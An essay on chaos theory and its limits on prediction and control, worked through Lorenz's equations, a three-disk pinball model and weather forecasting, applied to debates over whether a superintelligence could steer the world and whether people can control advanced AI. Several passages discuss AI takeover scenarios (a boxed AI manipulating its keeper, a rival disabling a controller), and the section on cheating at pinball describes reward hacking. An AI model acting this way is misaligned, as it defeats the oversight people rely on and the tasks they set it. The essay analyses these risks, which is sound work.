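# Chaos and the Limits of Predicting and Steering Complex Systems, as Applied to Advanced AI

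## Chaos, prediction horizons and why they matter for advanced AI

Chaos occurs when a system follows definite rules but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until the outcomes are unrelated. A forecaster who knows the rules perfectly but the starting state only approximately can predict such a system for a limited time. Weather is the standard example. Writers on artificial intelligence have used the idea in two disputes.

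One dispute is over whether chaos could keep a superintelligence from steering the world. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at almost all thinking tasks, but still bound by physical law. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no amount of intelligence can recover the information that chaos destroys, so a superintelligence could never foresee some things. Critics reply that people already manage in a chaotic world without foreseeing what it will do, and that a more intelligent agent would manage better.

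The other dispute is over whether chaos could keep people from steering such an AI. The essay *The Control Problem* argues that nobody can keep a self-sufficient AI safe in the long run, partly because small disturbances grow into large changes that the AI's own safeguards cannot simulate in advance.

Whether an AI can steer the world is a separate question from whether people can steer an AI and whatever it affects. Unlike the atmosphere, AI systems are designed by people, who can prefer designs that behave predictably. An unforeseeable world is reassuring to someone who fears an all-powerful scheming AI, but alarming to someone who has to vouch for what a machine will do next year.

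### Lorenz's three equations

The standard example of chaos is a stripped-down model of convection, the churning of a fluid layer that is warm at the bottom and cool at the top. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, cut a larger set of equations down to three:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − bz

Here x is the strength of the churning, and its sign gives the direction in which the fluid turns. The variable y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and z is how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. The model has no randomness. Lorenz set its three constants to σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. The constant r represents the strength of the heating, and 28 is slightly above the value (about 24.7) at which steady churning becomes unstable.

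Lorenz started the simulated flow close to rest and ran it on a Royal McBee LGP-30 computer at about one step a second. For some 1,650 steps, each of 0.01 time units, the flow's rate of turning oscillated around a steady value, and the oscillations slowly grew. Then the flow began to reverse direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one oscillation and sometimes after three or more.

Lorenz plotted the peak of z in each swing against the peak in the next. The points fell almost exactly on a tent-shaped curve, so each peak determined the one after it, and a peak above roughly 38.5 meant that the flow was about to reverse. An idealised version of the curve takes a number M between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is below ½, and replaces it with 2 − 2M if it is above ½. If two sequences start at 0.3 and 0.301, the gap between them starts at 0.001 and doubles with each step. After seven steps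 one number is 0.4 and the other is 0.528. They are now on opposite sides of ½, and from then on knowing one is little help in guessing the other.

Chaos needs both the doubling, which pulls nearby numbers apart, and the fold at ½, which keeps them between 0 and 1. Compound interest on a debt also magnifies small differences exponentially, but the debt grows without bound, and a one per cent error in the opening balance is still a one per cent error decades later. Venturi's university course notes, *Lyapunov exponents*, therefore define a system as chaotic if its motion stays bounded and it has at least one positive Lyapunov exponent.

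The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which a small error grows. If two starting states differ by a small amount δ, after a time t they differ by about δ·e^(λt). The inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A system with three variables has three exponents, but the largest soon dominates the error's growth. For Lorenz's equations, Venturi computes a largest exponent of 0.901 per time unit, and *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, a page of reference code, gives 0.906. At that rate an error doubles about every 0.77 time units. One swing takes about 0.7 time units, so the error grows almost as fast as in the toy version, where it doubles every swing.

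### How far ahead a forecast reaches

The growth law leads directly to a limit on forecasting. Let δ be the error in the starting state and Δ the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast is good until the first has grown into the second, at a time T when

δ·e^(λT) = Δ

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose the starting error in Lorenz's model is δ = 10⁻⁶ and the tolerance is Δ = 10. This tolerance is generous, because x ranges only from about −20 to 20, so a forecast that is off by 10 has lost most of its content. The ratio Δ/δ is 10⁷, and its natural logarithm is 16.1. Dividing by 0.906 gives a T of about 18 time units, or about 25 swings.

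Making the measurement a thousand times more exact extends the horizon by 7.6 units, to about 25.4. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 7.6. In *Lecture 9*, Kartofelev (2024) works through a similar case with a tighter tolerance, where an initial measurement a million times more exact makes the forecast only 2.5 times as long.

With a tolerance this loose, T is close to the usual meaning of "prediction horizon", the time after which a forecast of the system's exact path is no better than a guess from its long-run statistics. The exponential law breaks down at about the same time. As Kartofelev notes, two paths cannot get further apart than the width of the region they move in, so the gap between them levels off.

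The formula gives an average, and individual forecasts vary around it. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, uses the same three equations to show that some starting states are far more predictable than others. A small ring of uncertainty around one starting state does not grow at all for a time, while a ring around another, nearly midway between the two directions of turning, soon spreads over both. Palmer also points out that in the 1963 model, reducing the starting error always extends the forecast, and that Lorenz proposed in 1969 that this is not true of some fluids.

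The mathematical core of Heninger and Johnson's argument about superintelligence is correct. Exponential improvements in measurement extend the prediction horizon only linearly, and some initial error can't be removed because thermal and quantum effects disturb every system at the smallest scales. But the horizon also scales with the Lyapunov time, 1/λ. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold always adds about seven Lyapunov times, which may be a few seconds or a few centuries depending on the system. Someone who knows that a system is chaotic but doesn't know its λ therefore knows very little about how far ahead a clever forecaster could predict it.

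### Path, statistics and bounds

"Unpredictable" is also too coarse a word for a chaotic system past its prediction horizon. Chaos limits how far ahead one can predict the system's path (exactly what will happen), but it doesn't necessarily limit prediction of its statistics (how often each kind of event happens) or its bounds (the range it never leaves).

Nobody can forecast from a realistic measurement which way Lorenz's fluid will be turning 1,000 time units from now. But if the fluid's long-run averages do not depend on where it starts, it must spend half its time turning each way, because the equations are unchanged when x and y both switch sign. According to Venturi's notes, the averages are the same from almost every starting point for one well-behaved class of chaotic systems. Climate is also a matter of long-run averages, so a farmer can know the usual rainfall in April without knowing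 whether it will rain on the ninth.

Statistical predictions can fail too. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose statistics drift unpredictably, and others that settle into quite different patterns depending on how they began. In either case, a long record of past behaviour may be a poor guide to the odds of future outcomes.

Bounds can be sturdier. Knill, in *The Lorenz System*, a Harvard lecture handout, proves one for Lorenz's equations with the help of a single quantity:

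V = rx² + σy² + σ(z − 2r)²

V is a kind of squared distance from the point (0, 0, 2r), with the directions weighted differently. To find out how it changes, differentiate it and substitute the three equations. The awkward terms in xyz and xy cancel, and what remains is

dV/dt = −2σ[rx² + y² + b(z − r)² − br²]

Outside the ellipsoid rx² + y² + b(z − r)² = br², the bracket is positive, so V always falls and the system moves back inward.

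A path can leave the ellipsoid for a while, so the ellipsoid is not quite the boundary of the safe region, but the path cannot climb to a high value of V. For Lorenz's constants, the largest V anywhere on the ellipsoid is about 33,451. If c is slightly above that, say 33,500, all states with V ≤ c form a larger ellipsoid around the first. V is falling everywhere on the larger ellipsoid's surface, so paths cross it only inwards. A system that starts inside stays there, and one that starts outside enters in finite time. Inside, x is within 35 of zero, y is within 58 of zero, and z is between −2 and 114.

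A region like this, which the system never leaves once inside, is called an invariant set. The proof did not use λ or require an exact starting state, so a forecaster with poor instruments gets the same guarantee as one with perfect instruments, as long as both can tell that the system began inside. Kartofelev describes a chaotic system confined this way as "locally unstable yet globally stable".

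The example is not unusual. Lorenz described the general case in 1963. If, whenever a system's energy is above some level, friction or another loss drains energy faster than outside forcing supplies it, every path ends up trapped below that level.

The guarantee holds only for the equations, and a real tank of fluid stops obeying them if somebody kicks it. The bound is also loose. In 6,000 steps of Lorenz's run, z never rose much above 48, less than half of what the bound allows. And a bound is only useful if everything inside it is acceptable. This one allows the fluid to turn in either direction, so it doesn't help someone who needs it to turn clockwise. Getting a narrower region usually requires acting on the system.

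### Steering with and without correction

Most of the methods at issue in the AI disputes are forms of model-based control, which means choosing actions by using a model to predict their effects. This control can be open-loop or feedback. An open-loop controller fixes all its actions in advance, like someone aiming a cannon. A feedback controller repeatedly measures the system and corrects it to reduce errors before they grow large, like someone driving a car.

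*The Control Problem* breaks the feedback loop into steps. The controller detects the state of its surroundings through sensors, models them, simulates what will happen next, compares the result with its goal, acts to correct the difference, and then starts again with detection.

Chaos makes it much harder to steer a system without regular corrections than with them, and the growth law shows by how much. Suppose that a system with Lorenz's λ of 0.906 has to stay within 0.03 of a chosen path for 100 time units, and that each correction can bring it back to within 0.01. With one correction per time unit, the error grows from 0.01 to about 0.025 before the controller reduces it again, and this cycle can continue for as long as the corrections do. The horizon formula gives the longest safe gap between corrections as ln(0.03/0.01)/0.906, or about 1.2 time units. Without corrections, the same task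 would need a starting error of about 10⁻⁴¹, which no instrument will ever achieve.

So feedback needs a forecast only as long as the gap between corrections, plus the time a correction takes to work. The controller must also be able to see the relevant part of the system, push it hard enough, and never stop correcting it. A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay on the forum LessWrong, made the last point against the more excited claims about steering chaos, arguing that a chaotic system stops doing what the controller wanted once the controller loses contact with it.

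Much of the first dispute looks different in this light. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's essay, criticizes scenarios in which a boxed AI says something to its keeper that slightly alters the keeper's tone of voice with the next person. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending in nanofactories and everyone's death. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could plan this, because the chain is bound to pass through something chaotic. That seems right, because the plan is open-loop, with no corrections after the AI's first remark. The argument tells us much less about an AI that can watch what happens and try again. AI Impacts accepts this for the weather, which it describes as partly controllable by someone who adjusts the inputs daily.

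*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues more broadly that if chaos were everywhere and made planning impossible, humans could not succeed either, yet they do. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if humans had already exploited nearly all the regularity in the world, and the essay argues that there is no good reason to think they have. This is a fair objection, but it leaves open how much regularity remains, which surely differs from one field to the next. AI Impacts examines some of these fields and infers that a few tasks, including pinball, have a low skill ceiling, which is the best performance any agent could reach, however intelligent.

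The second dispute also concerns a feedback loop, but with a different controller. *The Control Problem* is right that nobody can simulate the distant consequences of an AI's actions in detail, but a controller that measures again next week does not need a simulation that stays accurate for ten years. Chaos strengthens the essay's case where harmful effects escape measurement or cannot be undone by the time anyone notices them. The essay raises both possibilities, and its argument depends more on them than on chaos.

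Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that a controller with a tight feedback loop can cancel the influence of a far more intelligent rival that acts only occasionally, unless the rival disables the controller. This matters to both disputes. Speed and access can partly substitute for intelligence, and whether they favour people or the AI depends on who has more of them.

### What does and does not count as chaos

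All of this applies to systems that really are chaotic, and the word gets used much more widely than that.

Chaos differs from randomness. Lorenz's program produces the same output, reversals included, each time it starts from exactly the same digits. According to standard quantum theory, nothing determines in advance when a radioactive atom will decay, so measuring the atom better would not help predict when it will happen. In practice the two mix, because chaos can magnify the random jostling of molecules until it is visible. The distinction still matters for control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, calls the control of deterministic systems "a much easier and theoretically solvable problem". Definite rules do make a system easier to study and to bound, but they do not by themselves make it predictable. Lorenz's fluid is deterministic,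 yet its path cannot be predicted far ahead.

Unpredictability can also come from missing knowledge, which is different from chaos. A burglar can't predict the combination of a stranger's safe, but the combination isn't chaotic, and the burglar would know it after seeing it written down. A superintelligence would be good at removing this kind of ignorance. In a chaotic system, the error that remains after all measurement and reasoning grows exponentially. Any argument that chaos would stop an AI therefore has to show that the obstacle is this remaining error rather than a human shortage of data or ideas.

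Complexity is no guide either. A computer chip has billions of parts and does the same thing every time, while Lorenz needed three variables.

Proving that a system is chaotic is hard. Even for his three equations, Lorenz had only strong numerical evidence, and he wrote that his conclusions could not count as mathematically proven. Warwick Tucker supplied a computer-assisted proof in 1999. Chaos is harder to establish in messier systems. AI Impacts counts fluids among the best-established cases and is much more tentative about the rest. Traffic may be chaotic at some flow rates. Large food webs probably can be chaotic, but it is difficult to tell chaos among the animals from chaos in the weather they live under. Electrical recordings of whole brains are unpredictable, but outside a few unusual conditions such as epileptic seizures, researchers struggle to tell whether they show chaos or noise.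 In markets, traders look for patterns and trade on them, which changes the patterns and adds a source of unpredictability that Lyapunov exponents don't measure.

Some systems may be chaotic in ways that make no difference to people. The Earth's mantle churns by convection, like Lorenz's fluid, but it moves slowly, and AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be shorter than 100,000 years.

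## Pinball: does an unpredictable ball limit a player's skill?

AI Impacts uses pinball as its most detailed example to argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. The physics holds up well, but the conclusion about skill does not follow from it.

Heninger and Johnson start with Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 idea of an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore predict the whole future. If the world worked like that, a sufficiently intelligent agent could excel at anything. Heninger and Johnson grant their superintelligence unlimited memory and computing power, and ask what it still could not do. A human might already be close to the best possible performance at a task, either because the task is so easy that people do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that nobody, however intelligent, can do it well.

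AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a machine can't do better. Chess is hard enough to leave much room for improvement on human play, and the best computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. Pinball represents tasks that are too hard for anyone, because a player can't plan the next move if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

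The general argument is that doing well at many tasks requires predicting what each possible choice would lead to. Chaos makes some of those predictions impossible, and without better predictions, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. AI Impacts adds that a chaotic task may still take great skill, since good rules of thumb are hard to find, but that each further increase in intelligence helps less. This matters for AI risk because if people were already near the ceiling on the skills that would decide a conflict with an AI, the AI's advantage would be small.

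### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) reduces the game to three round disks near the top of the table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball never slows down, and the aim is to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, where b = R sin θ. Now shift the path sideways by a tiny distance db₀. The point of impact moves round the disk by an angle dθ, where db₀ = R cos θ dθ. The surface there is tilted by dθ compared with before, so the rebound turns by twice as much, 2dθ. By the time the two paths have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives the new error:

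db₁ ≥ (2L / R cos θ) db₀ ≥ (2L/R) db₀ = 5 db₀

A head-on hit multiplies the error by 5, and a glancing hit at 60 degrees multiplies it by 10. After N bounces, the error is at least 5ᴺ times its initial size.

Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom. The error grows fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces it is about 244 million (5¹²) times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one of two paths that started an atom's width apart hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it. Starting a thousand times more precisely would add only about four predictable bounces, according to the horizon formula. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the ball's path is predictable for about three bounces. Making the launcher a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine.

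This estimate of the horizon is too high because it ignores the error in direction that the ball carries from one bounce to the next. For a ball going straight back and forth between two disks, including that error raises the factor from 5 to about 6.9 and shortens the horizon to about ten bounces.

Heninger's appeal to quantum mechanics is weaker. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum on the combined uncertainty in an object's position and momentum, and Heninger takes it to rule out placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. But for an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the principle would allow an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ m. Roughness and heat are likelier obstacles at that width, since the ball and the disks are made of constantly jostling atoms. Correcting this hardly changes the result, because placing the ball ten million times more precisely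 than an atom's width would make only about ten more bounces predictable.

### From predicting the ball to playing the game

Heninger then moves from forecasting to skill, concluding that if you cannot predict what will happen, you "cannot plan a strategy that allows ...".

An unpredictable ball does not limit a pinball player's skill, as Heninger's description of professional play shows. Professionals catch the ball with a flipper and then aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically, because it may come out of them straight down the middle, where no flipper can reach it. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game" and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

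A pinball player can correct for the ball's unpredictability during the game. Catching the ball removes the error that has built up, and the next shot starts from a known position, so the player has to predict the ball's path only as far as the ramp. In the essay's three-disk version, someone launches the ball once and then watches, which is open-loop control. This does limit skill, because any bounces after the first dozen or so are luck. According to the essay, a real table must be even harder to predict because it is more complicated than three disks. That may be true when no one is controlling the ball, but the three-disk version leaves out the player's ability to intervene.

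Suppose a player gets the ball safely back with probability p on each shot. The player then takes 1/(1 − p) shots on average before losing the ball, which is 10 shots at a 90 per cent success rate, 100 at 99 per cent and 1,000 at 99.9 per cent. Missing a tenth as often makes the game ten times as long. Among the disks, aiming ten times more exactly adds only 1.4 bounces. Extra skill therefore helps a player far more in returning the ball than in aiming it among the disks.

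One critic of the essay asserted that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop only from fatigue. The critic cited no record of this, but the objection requires only that scores depend heavily on skill, which Heninger accepts. Scores may still have a limit. If one shot in 10,000 ended in a bounce that no player could save, even a perfect player would average only 10,000 shots per ball. But that figure would depend on the layout of the table and the reach of the flippers, and the 12-bounce calculation does not estimate it. If the horizon among the disks were 120 bounces instead of 12, a player who never sent the ball there would score the same.

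Heninger never claimed that people can't get high scores at pinball, though some critics have described the essay as a proof of this. His mistake was setting out to show a limit on skill and then proving a limit on forecasting. AI Impacts' companion page on AI safety is more careful. It acknowledges that an AI could outplay humans by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic areas, and that chaos makes pinball more about reacting to new information than planning ahead. In its work on the brain, AI Impacts also grants that people might be controllable even if they are not predictable.

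### Trading speed for precision and force

The most useful idea in the critics' replies is that faster correction, better prediction and more forceful intervention can substitute for one another, as Heninger's own numbers illustrate.

Imagine a player who can push the ball while it is among the disks, perhaps with a magnet under the table, once every n bounces. Just after a push, the ball is within a distance δ of where the player wants it. By the next push the error has grown to at least 5ⁿδ. The player keeps control only if this is no larger than Δ, the biggest error that a push can undo:

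5ⁿδ ≤ Δ

The table gives the largest δ that the player can afford, using the factor of 5 for every bounce.

| Bounces between pushes | Weak push (can undo 2 mm) | Strong push (can undo 2 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 mm | 4 mm |
| 3 | 0.016 mm | 0.16 mm |
| 6 | 0.00013 mm | 0.0013 mm |
| 12 | a tenth of an atom's width | about an atom's width |

A player who pushes after every bounce can tolerate an error of a few millimetres, but a player who pushes only once every 12 bounces again faces Heninger's limit.

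Pushing more often helps far more than pushing harder or aiming better, because errors in aim grow exponentially with the number of bounces between pushes. A push ten times stronger makes up for aim ten times worse, but it allows only 1.4 more bounces between pushes. If the player pushes at every bounce instead of every 12th, aim can be nearly 50 million times worse.

A fast controller can therefore succeed with little intelligence. A robot hand from Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory in Tokyo beats people at rock-paper-scissors without modeling what they are thinking. Its high-speed camera detects which shape the human hand is starting to form, and the robot forms the winning shape before the human has finished. Gamblers have gained an edge at roulette in a similar way, by timing the ball and the wheel after the spin has begun, when they have much less of the motion left to predict.

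The inequality shows that a system that is harder to predict can also be harder to control, so critics go too far when they say the two difficulties are unrelated. If each bounce multiplied the error by 50 instead of 5, the player would need faster, finer or stronger pushes. And if each push were so imprecise that it left an error of more than Δ/5, the player would lose control even with a push after every bounce, however good the player's model of the ball.

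### Changing or cheating the machine

A player who cares only about the score has other options. *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, by Gwern, one of the critics, lists dozens of them. To make the ball easier to control, a player could swap in magnetic balls and steer them from outside, or string nylon thread across the table as an invisible barrier. Someone with access to the electronics could reprogram the chips. It might be simpler to find an obscure machine on which nobody has set a good score, or to bribe the owner to edit the list of high scores, which would make the ball's path irrelevant.

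This reply misses the point if the claim is about playing pinball by the rules, but it is fair if the claim is about what a superintelligence could get done. An AI that wanted a high score would have no reason of its own to respect the rules that make the game interesting. AI researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure.

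Still, a long list of possible tricks does not show that any of them would work against someone watching for them. A safeguard's value also depends heavily on whether a cheat who fails can try again. A safeguard that stops nine attempts in ten is nearly useless against someone who can try a hundred times, but quite good against someone who loses all access to the machine after the first failure.

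### Does the argument prove too much?

The broader objection is that if chaos made planning impossible, people could not have travelled to the Moon or lived through winters in Antarctica.

Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability, so they do not defend the argument in that strong form. AI Impacts also doubts a claim by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because humans are bad at many things that do not look inherently unpredictable. The disagreement is then about how much usable regularity in the world humans have missed.

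Anyone who relies on chaos for protection has to answer "very little", yet that answer must leave room for all the progress people can be expected to make without a superintelligence. It must also rule out ways around a chaotic process as well as ways through it. Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons. One starts a process that nobody can predict even a moment ahead, and the other pays out the largest possible prize. The agent will soon learn to press the second button, and the chaos behind the first won't reduce its winnings. The ramp plays the same role for a professional pinball player as the second button does for the agent.

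An AI competing with people also doesn't have to get near the ceiling. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern answers a similar argument, that AI must stay weak because many problems require steeply more computing power as they grow, partly by arguing that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. In pinball, for example, raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the game ten times as long. But the size of the effect depends on the task. If two players each launch the ball at the disks once and can't touch it afterwards, even a large difference in intelligence will barely affect the results.

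Chaos does rule out particular plans, and Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024) finds it useful for that reason. The blog post features Hastings Greer, who writes software for designing trebuchets, the medieval siege engines that hobbyists now use to throw pumpkins. An automatic search for the longest throw tends to find designs that work only through a coincidence in how the parts swing, which a real machine would never reproduce. One remedy is to simulate each design several times from slightly different starting positions and to stop trusting the simulation once the runs diverge. A pinball shot up the ramp would pass the same test, but a shot into the disks would fail. A superintelligence would also have to find plans that pass.

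Pinball is an easy case for critics of the skill-ceiling argument. The ball is in plain view, the flippers are quick, and the ramps are designed to return the ball. If the owner removed the flippers but left the disks, Heninger's ceiling would apply again, even though the ball and the growth of errors would be the same. So anyone who claims that an AI could steer a chaotic system needs to explain how it would get the kind of control that flippers give a player, including what it would measure and how often, what it would push with, and whether the push would take effect in time.

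Anyone who claims that an AI could not steer the system has to show that nothing could play that part. AI Impacts acknowledges that this is difficult, because even when a system is known to be chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, make it irrelevant, or choose which chaotic pattern the system will follow. AI Impacts therefore expects fewer systems to be truly unpredictable than are chaotic.

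## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

An error in predicting the ball's path among the three pinball disks grows at least fivefold with every bounce, however small the error is. More accurate measurements help less in the atmosphere, because small errors there grow faster than large ones. There may therefore be a limit to how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, no matter how accurate their instruments, unless the instruments were perfect. The usual estimate of this limit is about two weeks. AI models now produce some of the best forecasts, and researchers have begun using them to argue about whether the two-week limit is real.

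### Two butterfly effects

People usually use "the butterfly effect" to mean the exponential growth of errors in Lorenz's three equations of 1963. In that model, more accurate initial conditions always make it possible to forecast further ahead. The butterfly comes from a talk Lorenz gave in 1972, in which he asked whether the flap of its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. As Palmer explains, the talk was an informal account of Lorenz's 1969 technical paper, which made a much more pessimistic claim.

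A low-pressure system about 1,000 km across contains many clouds, and each cloud contains many eddies. Lorenz noted in the talk that errors in the position and strength of such a system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Motions at all these scales affect one another, so an error in an eddy spreads to the cloud and eventually to the whole system. In Lorenz's 1969 calculation, individual cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

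Palmer uses some simple arithmetic to show why this leads to a fixed limit. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that the observations are perfect, so that this simplification is the only source of error, and that the model can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Then somebody buys a bigger computer and halves the width of the boxes. The remaining errors start at a smaller scale, where they grow twice as fast. They take 3.5 days to spread to the scale of the old boxes, and only then do the original seven days begin. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days, and so on:

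7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + … = 7/(1 − ½) = 14 days

Even an infinitely powerful computer would only double the original range.

The horizon formula for Lorenz's 1963 model assumed that errors of every size grow at the same rate λ. If the rate depends on the size of the error, ε, the time it takes an error to grow from δ to Δ is

T = ∫ dε / (λ(ε) ε), taken from δ to Δ

With a constant λ, the integral gives the old result, (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), which increases without limit as δ shrinks. But if small errors grow faster, with λ(ε) = c/εᵃ for some positive a, the integral is (Δᵃ − δᵃ)/(ac), which stays below Δᵃ/(ac) however small δ is.

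The forecast limit disappears only if the starting error is exactly zero. Palmer calls this a singular limit and compares it to finding part of a maggot in an apple you have bitten. The smaller the piece you find, the more of the maggot you have eaten, but if you find none, there may never have been one.

Palmer's series uses a factor of one half as an illustration. The real factor depends on how the wind's energy is divided among motions of different sizes. Physicists describe this with a wavenumber k, which is larger for smaller motions, and an energy proportional to k⁻ᵖ. An eddy's turnover time, which roughly sets how fast errors grow at its scale, is then proportional to k^((p−3)/2). In three-dimensional turbulence p is 5/3, so halving the scale multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. With that factor, the series adds up to about 19 days instead of 14. If p is 3, the time is the same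 at every scale, so each halving adds as much as the one before and there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

This matters because p is close to 3 for the atmosphere's large weather patterns and falls to about 5/3 only below roughly 400 km. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model is that he emphasised results for 5/3 at the scale of weather systems, where both theory and observation favour 3. Whether the horizon is finite therefore depends on how the smaller motions behave and how strongly they affect the larger ones.

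The two-week figure doesn't come from the theory either. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory "says nothing about the rate of decay" of predictability. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In the early atmospheric model they had, errors doubled every five days. More realistic simulations since then have given slightly longer limits. In some, errors stop growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

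### What the Navier–Stokes proof settles

Weather models solve approximations of the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite forecast horizon was a rigorous property of these equations. He connected the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth.

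Mathematicians and AI systems solved the prize problem in 2026. In September, the AI company OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity in a finite time. At a singularity, as Quanta Magazine explains, an infinitesimally small part of the fluid begins to flow infinitely fast, though the fluid's total energy stays finite. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the result a milestone and noted that its strategy was closely related to one suggested by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had announced a similar singularity, also under a smooth outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction).

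Blow-up is different from a loss of predictability. A proof of blow-up shows that one flow breaks down, while predictability depends on how quickly two nearly identical flows drift apart. Lorenz's 1963 fluid is unpredictable although it never blows up. A blow-up could also be quite predictable, if all the flows that started nearby blew up in about the same place at about the same time.

The two questions are still related, because as long as a flow stays smooth, its later state depends continuously on its starting state. Two flows would then stay close for a month if they started out similar enough. So a proof that every flow stays smooth would have refuted the strictest version of Lorenz's 1969 claim, at least for these equations. OpenAI's proof rules out that refutation, but it doesn't establish the claim.

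*Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), a mathematical explainer, separates three possibilities: flows always stay smooth, singularities can form but the equations still allow only one future, or singularities can form and the equations allow several. OpenAI's proof rules out the first possibility for fluids pushed by an outside force, but does not settle which of the other two is true. It relies on a specially constructed flow that may have little in common with ordinary weather. Bradshaw (2024) suggests that small disturbances to a singular flow might produce multiple solutions. If so, singularities and unpredictability would be more closely connected, but proving that singularities form does not by itself establish that connection.

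Forecasters don't need the answer. Viscosity smooths out the motion of air at scales of about a millimetre, and boxes 10 km wide reach that size after their width is halved about 23 times. By then, the total of Palmer's series is within a tenth of a second of 14 days. At still smaller scales, more accurate starting data might again extend the forecast without limit, but each halving would add only seconds at most. Palmer and two colleagues drew a similar distinction in *The real butterfly effect* (2014). They argued that simulations and real forecasts support the effect for errors much smaller than weather systems but still much larger than the scales at which viscosity dominates.

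### Why the horizon changes from day to day

Errors much larger than the effect of a butterfly's wingbeat currently limit weather forecasts. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe three stages in which a tiny error would grow. It would first grow extremely fast in storms and heavy rain, putting the clouds in completely different places within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and the air flowing out of the cloud tops would then spread the error over a wider area. Finally, it would grow along with the large weather systems until even the planetary patterns were unpredictable. Errors in today's measurements are so large that a forecast begins in the last stage.

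Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would become dominant only if forecasters cut their starting errors to about a tenth of the present level. Until then, the atmosphere behaves much like the 1963 model, and each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by about the same amount of time. In *AI meets its match*, Sidik (2023) made the same point about an earlier study by Selz and Craig. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms in which the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths, and suggested that errors in the large patterns may often be what limits regional forecasts. Forecasters may therefore gain more by improving their measurements of large patterns than by tracking small eddies.

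How far ahead the weather can be forecast also depends on the day, just as some starting states in Lorenz's 1963 model are more predictable than others. Using the same equations, Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995) showed in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell* that an average error-doubling time need not be typical of the system. Two weeks is likewise an average for weather, and forecasts can reach further on some days and fail earlier on others.

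To find out whether the atmosphere is in a predictable state on a given day, forecasters run an ensemble, typically 50 forecasts from almost identical starting states, and check whether the forecasts stay close together. *The real butterfly effect* describes the rapid growth of small errors as intermittent and says that ensembles can warn of it.

An ensemble also lets forecasters estimate the probability of an event instead of predicting the atmosphere's exact path. If 15 of the 50 forecasts predict a flood in some district, the chance of a flood is about 30 per cent, provided the ensemble is well calibrated. Suppose an aid agency can send supplies in advance for $100,000, and this would prevent $500,000 of losses if the flood came. The agency should then send them whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 20 per cent. Palmer reports that aid agencies used to wait for the disaster because single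 forecasts were too unreliable, and that some now act when the forecast probability crosses a threshold of this kind.

Averaging the forecasts in an ensemble also helps, because errors that differ between forecasts partly cancel. Vonich and Hakim cite work in which averaging extended forecast skill to about 23 days, though an average of 50 forecasts is smoother than real weather.

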